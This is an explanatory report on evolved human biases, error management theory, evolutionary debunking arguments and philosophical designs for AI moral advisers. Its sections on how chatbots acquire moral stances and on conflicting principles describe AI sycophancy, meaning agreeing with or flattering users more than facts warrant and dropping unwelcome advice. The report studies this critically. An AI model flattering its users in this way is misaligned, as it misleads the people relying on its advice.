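# Using AI to correct evolved human biases, and the risks of letting it shape moral judgement

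## Evolved biases, and when they count as errors

An evolved bias is a systematic tendency in human judgement that natural selection in past environments plausibly explains, and that may mislead people today. One example is favouring members of one's own group over strangers. Some philosophers and engineers have proposed using artificial intelligence (AI) to offset such tendencies, for instance with systems that advise people on moral questions or help groups reach agreement. The proposal belongs to an older debate about moral enhancement, the deliberate improvement of people's moral judgement, motivation or conduct by technical means. The risk is that a system that can correct someone's moral judgement can also push it in a direction the person never chose and may not notice. Distinguishing the two requires knowing whether the original tendency was an error, which calling it a bias does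 not establish.

### Two ways natural selection can leave a bias

*The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006) defines a bias as a tendency to adopt one belief on less evidence than a person would require for the alternative. Someone who nearly always underestimates distances is biased, however small the errors, while someone who overestimates as often as they underestimate is inaccurate but not biased.

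The simpler evolutionary account of such tendencies is mismatch, in which a disposition that served people well where it evolved persists after the environment changes. Haselton and Nettle note that people are prone to fear snakes and spiders but not electrical outlets, which are much more dangerous in a modern house. People also recoil from diseased strangers and spoiled food, though road traffic and obesity are far more likely to kill them. Writers on mismatch often refer to the world of ancestral hunter-gatherers as the "environment of evolutionary adaptedness". As *On aims and methods of psychiatry* points out, that world was far from stable, with threats that ranged from microbes to rival tribes, so claims about which traits it favoured involve some guesswork.

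Error management theory, the other main account, explains biases without a change of environment. A creature judging under uncertainty can react to a danger that is absent or ignore one that is present, and these mistakes are rarely equally harmful. Over many generations, selection favours whatever disposition keeps the total harm down, even if it produces more mistakes.

The calculation is short. Let a false alarm cost *c* and a missed danger cost *m*, each measured against what the right choice would have cost, and let *p* be the probability that the danger is real. Reacting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *c*. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × *m*. Reacting is therefore the better choice whenever

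*p* > *c* / (*c* + *m*).

If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a missed predator does 100, the threshold for running is a 1/101 chance of a predator, just under 1%. Suppose an animal hears a hundred rustles in the grass, each with a 5% chance of hiding a predator. If it always runs, it will run needlessly about 95 times, for a total of 95 units of harm. If it never runs, it will be right about 95 times but suffer 500 units of harm from the other five.

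The physician Randolph Nesse named this the smoke detector principle, because people tolerate a smoke detector's false alarms when a hundred of them do less harm than one fire. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) gives an example in which fleeing from a noise uses 100 calories and a lion attack causes a loss equivalent to 10,000, so fleeing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion exceeds 1%. (The formula above gives the same answer, since the fleeing animal uses 100 calories even when the lion is real, and a miss therefore adds a loss of 9,900.) Nesse concludes that 99% of flights will be false alarms. Strictly, that figure holds for noises right at the threshold. Louder noises will more often mean a lion, but where lions are rare most flights will still be needless. Haselton and Nettle make a similar calculation for snakes and sticks. If sticks are nine times as common as snakes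 and overlooking a snake is fifty times as harmful as dodging a stick, an animal should treat a shape as a snake even when its appearance is five times as typical of a stick. If snakes are rare and almost harmless, the animal does better to ignore them.

None of this shows that the animal believes anything false. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, write the ratio *m*/*c* as *z*, which turns the threshold into 1/(1 + *z*). The threshold is one half when the two mistakes are equally bad, one third when one is twice as bad as the other, and one eleventh when it is ten times as bad, so even a modest imbalance changes behaviour a good deal. Their example is a film star who minds a missed chance so much more than a rejection that he will approach a woman if he thinks there is at least a 1% chance that she is interested. If 2% of women are interested, and he knows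 it, he will approach everyone and be rejected 98% of the time, even though his beliefs are accurate. McKay and Efferson also show that the same behaviour could come from overestimating the probability, overestimating the stakes, or many mixtures of both, so an observer cannot infer the belief from the behaviour. This matters for debiasing, which means any intervention meant to reduce a systematic error in a person's judgement. Giving accurate probabilities to someone who already has them will change nothing, and persuading that person to act on the likeliest outcome could do harm.

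The rule is limited because it treats each decision as if it were the only one. Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017), in *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, modelled an animal that burns a unit of energy at every step, gains two by foraging, and has to build up a reserve before it can breed. In their model, the animal should become bolder as predators become more common, whereas standard theory implies that it should become more cautious. This is because an animal that hides today must feed tomorrow among the same predators and with less in reserve. When they added a constant risk of death from other causes, caution first rose with the number of predators and then fell. An explanation of a bias based on which mistake harmed our ancestors less can therefore predict the wrong direction if it ignores how often they faced the choice.

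### Four biases and the evidence that they evolved

The rest of this report uses four tendencies as examples. In-group favouritism means treating members of one's own group better than outsiders, or trusting them more. Neglect of the number of victims means that concern does not grow in proportion to the number of people a harm affects. Omission bias means judging it worse to cause a harm by acting than to allow an equal harm by not acting. Preference for the present means giving a benefit or a harm less weight merely because it is further in the future. All four are common, but that does not show that natural selection produced them, because experiences that nearly everyone shares can also make a tendency common.

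In-group favouritism has the best evidence. In *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021) had 18,411 people play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains most by keeping everything, but both do better if both give than if both keep everything. In each of twelve decisions, players received 10 units and could give any number to a partner, who received double the amount given. Partners were from the player's own country, from another country, or of unstated nationality. On average, people gave more to compatriots. The difference was statistically reliable in 39 of the 42 countries and in the same direction in the other three. It was as large when choices stayed private as when players expected them to appear online. Wealth, religion and the quality of government did not predict its size.

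*The nasty neighbor effect in humans* reanalysed the same data person by person and found that 48% favoured their own nation, 32% gave more to outsiders and strangers, and 20% treated the two alike. The tendency Romano and colleagues found on average in every place they studied is therefore far from universal among individuals.

Nations come with histories, flags and schoolbooks, so they are a poor test of what is inborn. Psychologists therefore also use "minimal groups", a method introduced by Henri Tajfel and his students. Experimenters sort people into anonymous groups on a basis unrelated to the task, the members never meet, and each makes choices that affect the groups but not themselves, as *Is in-group bias culture-dependent?* describes. People still favour their own group. Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025), in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, divided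 1,850 people by their answers in a colour-naming task and found that the odds of a generous choice were about four and a half times as high when the other player belonged to the same group. (Participants had first competed for money against a member of the other group, which probably strengthened the effect.) The favouritism appeared in all 20 countries, but its size varied a lot, and it was larger where government worked less well. Small children behave similarly. *Differences in the Social Motivations and Emotions of Humans and Other Great Apes* reports that preschoolers put into a group with same-coloured T-shirts preferred to stay with it even when that meant losing a game. However, almost all such studies of children come from Western countries, as *The sense of belonging reduces ingroup favoritism in children* notes.

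In-group bias may not be innate, even though it is widespread and appears early. *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior* (Köster, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with eight red and eight blue simulated agents that began with random behaviour and no group preference. The agents learned from reward to collect resources and pair up with others that held similar ones. Colour did not affect the reward, yet agents that had spent more time with their own colour came to prefer it. The preference was strongest when the two colours never interacted, even if they could see each other across a wall, and it disappeared when the layout pushed agents to interact mostly with the other colour. Simulations cannot show how children acquire the bias, but this one shows that ordinary learning plus unequal familiarity is enough to produce one, and nearly all children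 grow up with unequal familiarity.

Evidence from infants might have separated the two explanations, but it has become weaker. In 2007 Hamlin and colleagues reported that babies preferred a puppet-like character who helped another up a hill to one who pushed it down, and many writers took this as a sign of an inborn moral sense. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues (2024), in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, repeated the test in 37 laboratories, with usable data from 567 infants. The infants chose the helper 49% of the time, no different from chance. That result concerns helping and not group membership, but it is a reason to be cautious about relying on a single striking infant study.

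Omission bias is well documented in adults. *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains* compared how wrong people found the same offence when someone committed it and when someone let it happen. The average rating dropped from 20.0 to 11.8 for injury and from 9.8 to 6.2 for cheating. Most of the other offences showed the same pattern, though for marijuana use the gap was too small to distinguish from chance. In medicine, the usual example is a person who refuses a vaccine of minimal risk against a common and dangerous disease. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* describes this as preferring the worse harm so long as it comes from doing nothing. The philosophers Savulescu and Persson, in *Moral Enhancement* (2012), trace the bias to small groups in which hurting someone was always easier than helping, so that rules against harm mattered most. But children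 also grow up under laws and household rules that mainly forbid acts, and we can't tell from adults' ratings whether the bias evolved or was learned.

People may neglect large numbers because humans evolved in bands of a hundred or so, where nobody had to choose between saving a thousand people and saving a million. This explanation is plausible but nearly untested, although researchers have documented the behaviour. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, note that sudden, rare outbreaks of plague in Zaire and India in the 1990s led to military quarantines, while the steady losses from HIV, tuberculosis and malaria did not, though those diseases killed far more people. Novelty and fear of contagion could explain much of this difference without any special insensitivity to numbers.

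The evidence that preference for the present evolved is stronger in one respect, because pigeons and rats also take a small reward now over a larger one later. But those delays last seconds or minutes. It is much less certain that the same disposition explains why voters give little weight to harm in the year 2100, which will mostly fall on other people.

### Old moral psychology, new dangers

Savulescu and Persson built the best-known case for moral enhancement on tendencies of this kind. Their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012) argues that human moral psychology is suited to life in small, close-knit societies with primitive technology, and that people therefore care mostly about the near future and about those near and dear to them. The *Summary of Unfit for the Future* calls this being "psychologically myopic".

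The argument starts from the premise that it is easier to kill than to save a life, and easier to injure than to cure. When people lived in groups of no more than about 150 and had only simple tools, one person could do little damage, and a morality that forbade direct harm to neighbours was enough. Technology has since enabled people to cause harm across the planet and far into the future, but their psychology has changed little. People still feel more responsible for what they do than for what they fail to prevent, and less responsible when they are one among many. They sympathise with a few individuals close by and mistrust strangers.

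Climate change triggers each of these weaknesses. Billions of people each add an amount of carbon dioxide too small to detect, so nobody feels like the cause. The worst damage will come late in the century, and much of it will fall on poor countries that emitted little. Savulescu and Persson compare the situation to the tragedy of the commons, in which herdsmen who share a pasture each do better by grazing more animals, whatever the others do, until the pasture fails. A herdsman has reason to hold back only if he trusts enough of the others to do the same, and that trust declines as the group grows. Weapons of mass destruction pose a different problem, because a very small number of people with ordinary human failings could be enough to end civilisation.

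They do not expect democracy to make up for this. Its defenders sometimes appeal to the jury theorem, which holds that if each voter is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, the majority in a large electorate is almost certain to be right. With 10,001 independent voters who are each right 51% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if a shared bias lowers each voter's chance of being right to 49%, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time.

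Savulescu and Persson conclude that moral education alone is not enough, and that researchers should look for biological means, such as drugs or genetic changes, to strengthen concern for distant people. They admit that such means may never work, and that the people who would have to develop and choose them are the same people whose morals need improving. Andersson (2014) states this difficulty in the title *Moral enhancement won't work for the very reason it is claimed to be desirable*. According to the survey by Berber (2025), *AI-Aided Moral Enhancement*, AI was proposed partly as a less invasive alternative. These proposals have the same problem, because someone has to decide what the system will count as an improvement.

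The diagnosis is also less certain than its urgency suggests. A tragedy of the commons does not require any evolved defect, because clear-headed herdsmen who care about their own families would overgraze too. Enforceable rules have saved many real pastures. The data from Romano and colleagues also do not suggest a fixed barrier between nations. Participants gave away roughly 40% of their units on average, and their preference for compatriots was small and weaker among people with more education. Still, the argument requires only that human nature be ill-suited to some very large risks, which is hard to deny for slow, diffuse and distant harms.

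### Does an evolutionary origin discredit a moral intuition?

Savulescu and Persson treat the old intuitions as unhelpful. Other philosophers go further and argue that knowing where an intuition came from gives a reason to stop trusting it. This is an evolutionary debunking argument, and Peter Singer and Joshua Greene have made the versions most relevant to bias.

Their usual example is a pair of imaginary cases in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most respondents think it acceptable to pull a switch that diverts the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. Most think it wrong to push a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, although this would also kill one person to save five. In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), Singer argues that for almost all of human history people could hurt one another only at close quarters, so evolution left us with a strong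 emotional response to pushing someone but none to pulling a switch. He thinks it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was available to our remote ancestors. Greene, a psychologist as well as a philosopher, compares such responses to a camera's automatic settings, which work well in familiar conditions but shouldn't be expected to cope with unfamiliar ones.

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

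1. People have a strong intuition that some feature of an act, such as physical closeness, makes a moral difference.
2. The best explanation of the intuition is that it helped our ancestors survive and reproduce.
3. It would have helped them whether or not the feature really makes a moral difference.
4. So having the intuition is no evidence that the feature does make a difference.
5. The principle on the other side, that everyone's welfare counts equally, has no such explanation and rests on reasoning.
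6. So where they conflict, people should follow the principle.

The second step is a scientific claim, and for most of the four biases it is still a conjecture. The third step matters more philosophically. Eyesight is also a product of natural selection, but nobody distrusts it for that reason, because it helped our ancestors by showing them what was really there. To discredit an intuition, one has to show that its usefulness had nothing to do with its truth. This is easy when someone mistakes a stick for a snake, since anyone can walk over and look. Ethics has no such independent check, and the origin of a belief does not by itself show that the belief is false. Parents' special concern for their own children is among the clearest products of natural selection in human psychology, yet few people regard it as a mistake.

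The fifth step is the most open to objection. Sympathy for suffering also evolved, and a principle of equal welfare would hardly move anyone who lacked it. Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek have replied that selection can explain sympathy for kin and allies but not concern for complete strangers, so the impartial principle must come partly from reason. That may be right about the principle's origin, but it does not show that the principle should prevail in every conflict. The philosopher Selim Berker makes a related criticism, that the evolutionary story and the brain scans add no support to Greene's argument. Readers are persuaded by the thought that closeness does not matter morally, which is an ordinary moral judgement and needs a moral defence.

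Psychologists also dispute the contrast between instinct and reason. *Deontological and Altruistic Guilt Feelings* rejects the view that judgements based on duties and prohibitions come from fast, automatic thinking while judgements based only on outcomes are rational. It holds that the two moralities defend different values, and that it is not for psychologists to say which is better.

Debunking arguments are therefore best treated as reasons to re-examine a judgement. Under a more modest standard, a tendency is an error if it conflicts with what the person already accepts. Giubilini and Savulescu describe people who hold egalitarian principles but whose racist intuitions distort their judgements. We can call this an error without a theory of moral truth, and much of the later work on AI moral advisers starts from cases like it. But by this standard, a person who sincerely believes that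 foreigners matter less is not making a mistake.

### The objection that many biases are good rules

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer challenges the charge of error on different grounds. *Biases in Social Judgment* (Haselton and Buss, 2003) lists him among those who hold that some well-known irrationalities are products of badly designed experiments. His best-known examples concern probability. Suppose 1% of women in a screening programme have breast cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers but wrongly flags 9.6% of healthy women. Asked for the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer, many people, including doctors, give an answer near 80%. Far more people get it right when the same facts are given as whole numbers: of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of those test positive, while about 95 of the 990 healthy women also test positive. The chance is therefore 8 in 103, or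 about 8%. Gigerenzer concludes that much of the supposed defect comes from stating the problem in percentages, a format that human minds never had reason to master.

His larger claim, called ecological rationality, is that a rule of thumb is rational if it fits the setting in which a person uses it. When the world is uncertain and data are scarce, a simple rule can beat an elaborate calculation, because the calculation fits chance patterns in the data that will not recur. For example, splitting savings equally among the available funds often does about as well as formulas designed to find the best mix. On this view, a researcher who finds that people depart from a textbook norm should first ask whether the norm suits the situation. Someone who trusts relatives and neighbours more than strangers may be using sound information about who is likely to repay trust. In a similar finding by Romano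 and colleagues, participants expected more cooperation from compatriots, and these expectations correlated with how much they favoured them.

The objection is strong against treating every departure from a formal rule as something to fix. It is weaker against claims of mismatch, because a rule that fits one setting can fail in another, and Savulescu and Persson's central complaint is that the setting has changed. It is also less useful when the dispute is over values. We can check whether a savings rule made money, but we can't judge whether a rule that favours compatriots "works" without first deciding whose interests count.

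### How a chatbot comes to have a moral stance

If people disagree about which of their tendencies are errors, the standard an AI system uses to judge them matters. Most of the systems researchers have tested are chatbots built on a language model, an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to produce text in reply. A chatbot's moral stance develops in stages, and nobody enters it as a finished theory.

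In the first stage, the model processes an enormous collection of books, websites and other writing, and learns to predict what comes next in a passage. If most texts that mention betraying a friend condemn it, the model will tend to continue such a passage with condemnation. It picks up people's arguments about right and wrong along with their biases, in proportion to how much each group wrote and how much of that writing the developer collected.

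At that point a model can imitate a saint or a bigot, depending on the text it is given. Developers narrow this range with further training on preferences. In one common method, human raters compare pairs of replies and mark the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot is then trained to produce replies that the second model scores highly. In another, the developer writes a set of principles and has an AI system grade replies against them. Either way, the result reflects the views of the hired raters or of the staff who wrote the principles. Raters also tend to like replies that agree with them, which is one source of sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user more than the facts warrant.

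The last influence is the system prompt, a set of instructions from whoever deploys the chatbot that gives it a role and aims. It doesn't change the model and works only while it is in place. With a few sentences, a company, a campaign or an experimenter can have the same model argue for a policy, argue against it, or only ask questions, and users usually don't see these instructions. Nobody at any stage has an agreed set of correct ethical answers to test the outcome against.

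### Terms for reading the experiments

To test whether a conversation with such a system changes people's judgement, researchers need a control group that goes through the same procedure without the element being tested, for example by chatting about a hobby instead of a moral question. They assign participants to groups at random, so that any differences between the groups at the start are due to chance. Without a control group, researchers couldn't tell whether people changed their minds because of the chatbot or because they had spent ten minutes thinking about the subject.

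Preregistration means that researchers record their predictions and planned analysis before they see the results. This stops them from trying twenty comparisons and reporting only the one that gave a positive result. Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup preregistered their predictions that in-group favouritism would be weaker in more religious countries and in more individualistic ones. In both cases, the data pointed the other way. Because the predictions were on record, a reader can see that the results count against the theories behind them. Without that record, a paper could have presented the same results as a discovery.

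An effect size measures how large a difference is. The most common one, *d*, is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores (their standard deviation). By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The favouritism that Romano and colleagues measured had a *d* of 0.22 overall, ranging from 0.05 in Peru to 0.44 in Venezuela. If two groups differed by 0.22 and their scores followed a bell curve, a random person from the higher group would outscore a random person from the lower group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Statistical significance means only that chance alone would rarely produce a difference as large as the one observed. With 18,411 participants, even a difference too small to matter can be statistically significant.

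## Philosophical designs for an AI moral adviser

An AI moral adviser is a system that tells a user what it would be right to do, or helps the user work it out. Philosophers began designing such systems several years before chatbots could hold a useful conversation about ethics. The designs are proposals on paper, and Berber knew of no tool built specifically for moral enhancement, although people could already ask general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT moral questions. Anyone who builds a moral adviser will face the same design choices as these philosophers.

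A single case makes these designs easier to compare. Suppose a donor has $1,000 to give. One charity's letter includes a photograph of a girl who will go blind without a $1,000 operation. A second charity would use the same sum to save the sight of twenty people, but its letter doesn't name or show them. The donor wants to help the girl. He is neglecting the number of victims, and the girl's photograph strengthens this bias. If both letters are accurate and everyone's sight matters equally, the second gift does twenty times as much good.

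### Watching the user's state

The earliest design is based on the idea that people's judgement is worse in some conditions than in others. In *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, Savulescu and Maslen (2015) proposed an AI that would monitor physical and environmental influences on a person's moral decisions, alert them to their biases, and advise them on what to do.

*Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants* (O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer, 2022) describes two parts of an AI moral adviser. A "moral environment monitor" tracks stress, lack of sleep, hormone levels, unwanted emotions and the like, and alerts the user when the readings are bad, so that they can postpone the decision or allow for the effect. A "moral reasoning prompter" asks the user a series of questions, such as whether the act would cross a line they had promised not to cross, and whether they expect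 to feel shame or remorse afterwards. According to *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara, 2021), the user picks basic values from a list and ranks them, and the system recommends whatever fits the ranking.

Suppose the donor opens his letters at eleven at night. The monitor detects that he is tired and upset and suggests waiting until morning. The system also warns him that people tend to give more when shown a single face than when shown a large number. It then recommends the second charity if he has put "help as many people as possible" at the top of his list, or the girl if he has put "respond to the need in front of me" there.

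The monitor would probably make little difference here, because a well-rested donor would feel the same pull. The warning about bias is more relevant. The question about remorse could even strengthen the bias by treating the donor's feelings as evidence, since he can easily imagine how he would feel about turning the girl away but will feel much less about twenty people he can't picture.

### Applying the user's own values

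Giubilini and Savulescu turned the advice component into a full design. They based it on the ideal observer, an imaginary judge that the philosopher Roderick Firth used in 1952 to explain what moral statements mean. Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact and can hold all of them in mind at once. It has no stake in the outcome and no passions, is consistent, and is otherwise like a normal person. Roughly, calling an act right means that such an observer would approve of it.

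Giubilini and Savulescu keep the detachment and the consistency but drop the claim that one verdict holds for everyone. Their adviser tells users what they ought to do given their own principles. Users can enter these principles directly. Those without a worked-out theory can answer questions about what they would find appropriate in various situations, and the system derives rules from the answers. Users can also choose a ready-made version, such as one programmed with help from a Catholic expert or a utilitarian philosopher (who judges acts by the total welfare they produce).

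The system then gathers the relevant facts, organises them by the user's criteria, recommends the best option, and ranks the rest. Giubilini and Savulescu point out that restaurant apps already work this way. An app that can find somewhere cheap and close can also find somewhere that avoids meat from intensive farms, and one American project had built something similar. Their main addition is a set of "moral filters", drawn up with a panel of moral experts, that would stop the system from advising people to kill or steal. They admit that killing and stealing are occasionally justified, but think such cases are too rare for the filters to make the adviser much less useful.

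The donor tells this system that he wants his money to do the most good and that he counts everyone equally. It looks up both charities and finds, say, that the second achieves its stated result only 60% of the time. The second charity would then help an expected twelve of its twenty people, while the first would help at most one, the girl, so the second still ranks higher. The photograph does not affect the ranking because the donor did not enter it as a criterion.

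A user may find the adviser's answer hard to accept. Giubilini and Savulescu expect this and consider it a strength. They imagine a utilitarian whom the system advises to give away half of his income. He might decide to give a third instead, or he might conclude that utilitarianism is too demanding and abandon it. Philosophers call this mutual adjustment between principles and particular judgements the search for reflective equilibrium. Through the same process, he could discover that he never really meant to count everyone equally.

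### Questioning the user

Lara thinks that both designs leave the user too little to do. The user enters some values and then accepts or rejects the result, without having to understand how one leads to the other. Without the system, the user would decide no better than before. Lara also quotes Savulescu and Maslen's admission that their system might encourage deference more than deep reflection.

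In 2020, Lara and Jan Deckers devised an alternative, a Socratic assistant that asks questions and tests the user's reasons but does not deliver verdicts. Lara extended the design alone a year later. The user first gives a tentative answer. The assistant then checks whether the facts support it, whether the key words have a clear meaning and whether the argument is valid, and presents the main ethical theories' positions on the issue. It also monitors the user's physical state, as the 2015 design does, and once the user has decided, it suggests how to carry out the decision.

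Lara calls his version SocrAI. Its designers would program it with the rules of good argument, and it would learn from experience how to apply them. For example, it might learn that users benefit more when it shows how a vague word leads to an odd conclusion than when it objects to the word immediately. Lara doesn't want it to have a humanlike or animal-like body or to imitate the user's moods, since attachment to the machine could weaken the user's independence. Users could stop at any point to ask where a fact came from.

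Suppose the donor tells SocrAI that he will help the girl because she needs it. The assistant asks whether the other twenty need it less. He says no, but the girl feels real to him. It asks whether a photograph of one of the twenty would change his mind. If so, his reason is more about photographs than need. The assistant then gives him the 60% figure, the utilitarian argument, and the opposing view that people may choose whom to help with their own money, and leaves the decision to him. He may still choose the girl. By this design's standards, the conversation has succeeded if he can now defend that choice.

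One of Lara's additions suits this case badly. He proposes using virtual reality to show users a situation from another person's position, so that they understand what that person thinks and feels. A headset can make one patient as vivid as the girl, but it can't make the number twenty vivid. Charities already use virtual reality to raise concern, and Lara warns that the compassion it produces is partial and easy to manipulate. As a precaution, he would have the simulated figures represent roles rather than particular personalities, but the donor would still be looking at one patient.

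Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, also prefer Socratic designs, because they think moral enhancement has to improve people's motives. Someone can know that a charity would make good use of their money and still spend it on frivolous things, and another correct verdict from an AI won't change that. Lara hopes people will act more readily on conclusions they worked out for themselves, though only experiments can show whether questioning has this effect.

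In 2021 Lara thought a human teacher would still be much quicker in conversation than a machine. Language models have largely removed that disadvantage, but they have not made people more willing to be questioned. Lara concedes that the method will appeal mainly to those who already want to examine their lives. Socrates also met people who avoided his questions, such as Euthyphro, who says he is in a hurry and leaves at the end of one of Plato's dialogues.

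### Models tuned to one person

Language models also made it possible to imagine an adviser that works out a person's values without a questionnaire. In *Know Thyself, Improve Yourself* (2024), Giubilini, Savulescu and colleagues proposed further training a language model on one user's writing and other information about that person. The system would infer the user's values from this material and track how they changed. It would then show the user what they seem to care about and help them consider what kind of person they want to become.

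O'Neill and colleagues had already listed several ways for a system to learn someone's values. It could use surveys, ask questions to fill gaps in what it knows about the person, watch what the person does, compare that with what other people do, or take corrections to its advice. They called some of these methods quite futuristic. They thought such a system could also be useful without giving advice, by pointing out where people's conduct conflicts with their own moral outlook.

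*AI Moral Enhancement* (Volkman and Gabriels, 2023) describes a partial precedent, a project that trained OpenAI's early language model GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Experts on Dennett often mistook the model's output for his own writing. But most people have published far less about their views than Dennett did, and imitating how someone writes is easier than predicting what they would endorse after reflection.

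The system might search ten years of the donor's messages and payments and find that he once told a friend it was unfair that publicity decides who gets help, but that each of his last eight gifts followed an appeal with a photograph. Showing him both facts could be very useful. To also recommend a charity, the system has to treat either the message or the gifts as better evidence of his values. Relying on the message would lead it to recommend helping the twenty, while relying on the gifts would lead it to recommend helping the girl. The records don't settle which should count for more, so the system's designers will have to decide, and that is partly a moral decision.

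### Replacing moral judgement or assisting it

All of these designs leave the final choice to the user. Volkman and Gabriels adopt Lara and Deckers's distinction between "exhaustive" enhancement, in which AI replaces human moral judgement, and "auxiliary" enhancement, in which AI assists it. Eric Dietrich proposed an extreme form of replacement in 2001, arguing that people should build morally superior robots and then let humanity die out. In a milder version, the machine would name the second charity and the donor would simply obey. If twenty people matter more than one, this gets the better result every time, even when he is reluctant.

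Volkman and Gabriels's main argument against replacement is that nobody could check the machine. To know that it gives the right answers, people would need to know the right answers already, and they don't. They accept that machines may become very good at something like moral reasoning. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a move that experts first took for a mistake and later admired. Meta's Cicero reached human level at Diplomacy, a game of negotiation and alliances. But those games have rules that determine who has won, and ethics has no equivalent. If people leave their moral thinking to a machine until their own judgement weakens, they will lose the ability to notice its errors.

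They also doubt that consistency and lack of emotion, which can make a machine look superior, are always virtues. In 1955 Rosa Parks broke the law in Alabama by refusing to give up her bus seat to a white passenger, and again by refusing to pay the fine. Anger at injustice helped drive the movement that followed. An AI that applied existing norms and laws consistently and without emotion would have told her to give up her seat. An AI adviser also needs to give reasons for its judgements, because without them other people can't tell whether those judgements are arbitrary or prejudiced.

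The argument about checking proves less than it first appears to, because people can test a machine on easy cases. They trust a calculator with sums they have never done because it gets the easy ones right, and they could likewise reject a moral adviser that approved of torture for fun. Checking is harder for biases that nearly everyone shares, because the human checkers would mark a correct answer as an error, much as the experts did with AlphaGo's move. Unfortunately, those are the biases for which replacement seemed most promising. The Parks example is a weaker objection, since it counts against a machine that enforces the prevailing rules but not against one that reasons well about justice. Whether a machine could do that is an open question. According to *Limitations of Computational Morality*, the claim that machines can have moral expertise assumes that moral expertise exists, and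 this assumption still needs to be examined using theories of moral knowledge.

Volkman and Gabriels's own design gives the user several AI mentors, each trained in a different tradition. A virtual Socrates, Epictetus and Confucius would argue with the user and perhaps with one another. They disagree with Lara here, because the real Socrates held views of his own and was not "a neutral librarian". A utilitarian mentor would press the donor on the numbers. A Confucian mentor might defend special duties to people the donor has a relationship with, and then ask whether looking at a photograph creates a relationship. Volkman and Gabriels admit that several competing mentors could make moral improvement harder, but they think philosophy should make it harder, though a donor with little time may disagree.

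### Whose values should the system apply?

Any design that assists has to get its values from somewhere, and Volkman and Gabriels think this creates a dilemma. An adviser that only makes people better informed and more consistent by their own standards has limited power to improve them. One that steers everybody towards particular values replaces the judgement of those who disagree, who must either obey it or carry on as before.

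An adviser could entrench the donor's bias if it learns his values from his past gifts. Suppose he gives someone he can see *k* times as much weight as someone he can't. Helping the girl is then worth *k* and helping the others is worth 20, so the system will recommend the girl whenever *k* is greater than 20. If each of his past gifts went to one visible person over more than 20 unseen ones, the system will estimate *k* at above 20. Even with better information and perfect consistency, it will then recommend what he was going to do anyway, because it treats his bias as one of his values.

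Giubilini and Savulescu have two replies. The first is that moral filters would stop the adviser from recommending murder or theft, but this does not help the twenty patients. The second is that the user's own values are only a starting point. They do not believe that moral truth varies from group to group, and they expect the adviser to develop people's views by showing them consequences, alternatives and the choices of admired moral leaders. They say it might ideally even act as a persuader. That would help with the donor, but someone would have to decide which leaders deserve admiration.

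Even the filters are less neutral than they look. Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, note that a rule against racial discrimination could clash with a user's wish to favour minority-owned businesses, and that a rule against all violence would forbid tackling an armed attacker. They also doubt that letting users pick their adviser solves the problem. They cite Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a young man torn between going to war and staying with his mother. If he consults a priest whose leanings he knows, he has already partly chosen his answer. Someone who selects a Catholic or utilitarian adviser has done much the same.

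Lara tries to avoid the dilemma by making the assistant strict about reasoning and neutral about values. He argues that many widely accepted moral positions would fail if people had to hold them consistently, define their terms and get their facts right, and that several incompatible positions would survive. This works for a donor who says he counts everyone equally, but not for one who sincerely thinks that people he can see matter more, because he can state that view clearly and without contradiction.

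The procedure isn't fully neutral either. Lara holds that moral values must be justifiable from an impersonal standpoint that gives equal consideration to everyone's beliefs and interests. This requirement is close to the impartial principle at issue in the dispute over evolutionary debunking arguments, and a person who puts family or compatriots first may well reject it. Some commitment of this kind is probably unavoidable, but designers can at least state what it is. O'Neill and colleagues describe outside influence on such assistants as inescapable, and training gives a chatbot a moral stance before anyone uses it.

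An assisting design can therefore correct biases that the user would reject, which includes many of them. When the user endorses a bias, the system must either leave it uncorrected or rely on a moral view that the user does not share.

### Principles that conflict and change

Liu and colleagues, psychologists and philosophers at Edinburgh, argue that people rarely have the settled values that the donor has so far been assumed to have. People's principles conflict daily and shift over time, sometimes abruptly, as when someone watches the video of George Floyd's murder. Moral judgements also vary with how a choice is framed. Liu and colleagues conclude that a person is never free of bias and able to enter his true values. The donor might put efficiency first on a quiet Sunday and compassion first on the night the letter comes. An adviser that treats Sunday's answer as his real view and the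 later one as a lapse has made a judgement that he did not make.

Bias can also return after the advice is given, because deciding whether to follow a recommendation is itself a moral decision, and people tend to accept what suits them. Liu and colleagues cite studies in which people's willingness to act on an AI system's verdict depended on whether it matched their existing political and moral intuitions. If the adviser also learns from which recommendations its user accepts, it will gradually stop making unwelcome ones. This is another way it would become sycophantic, even if the first version gave excellent advice.

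A model tuned to one person answers part of this criticism, because it can follow changes that the user would forget to enter. But the change alone doesn't show whether the person has learned something or has just seen an affecting picture. Giubilini and Savulescu could reply that a consistent adviser is meant to correct such swings. Liu and colleagues regard some of the variation as useful, since people have to respond to what is different about each new situation. The two views could be reconciled by letting the donor judge whether the difference between his answers is justified. An adviser could show him both answers side by side and ask, which is closer to the Socratic design than to the ideal observer.

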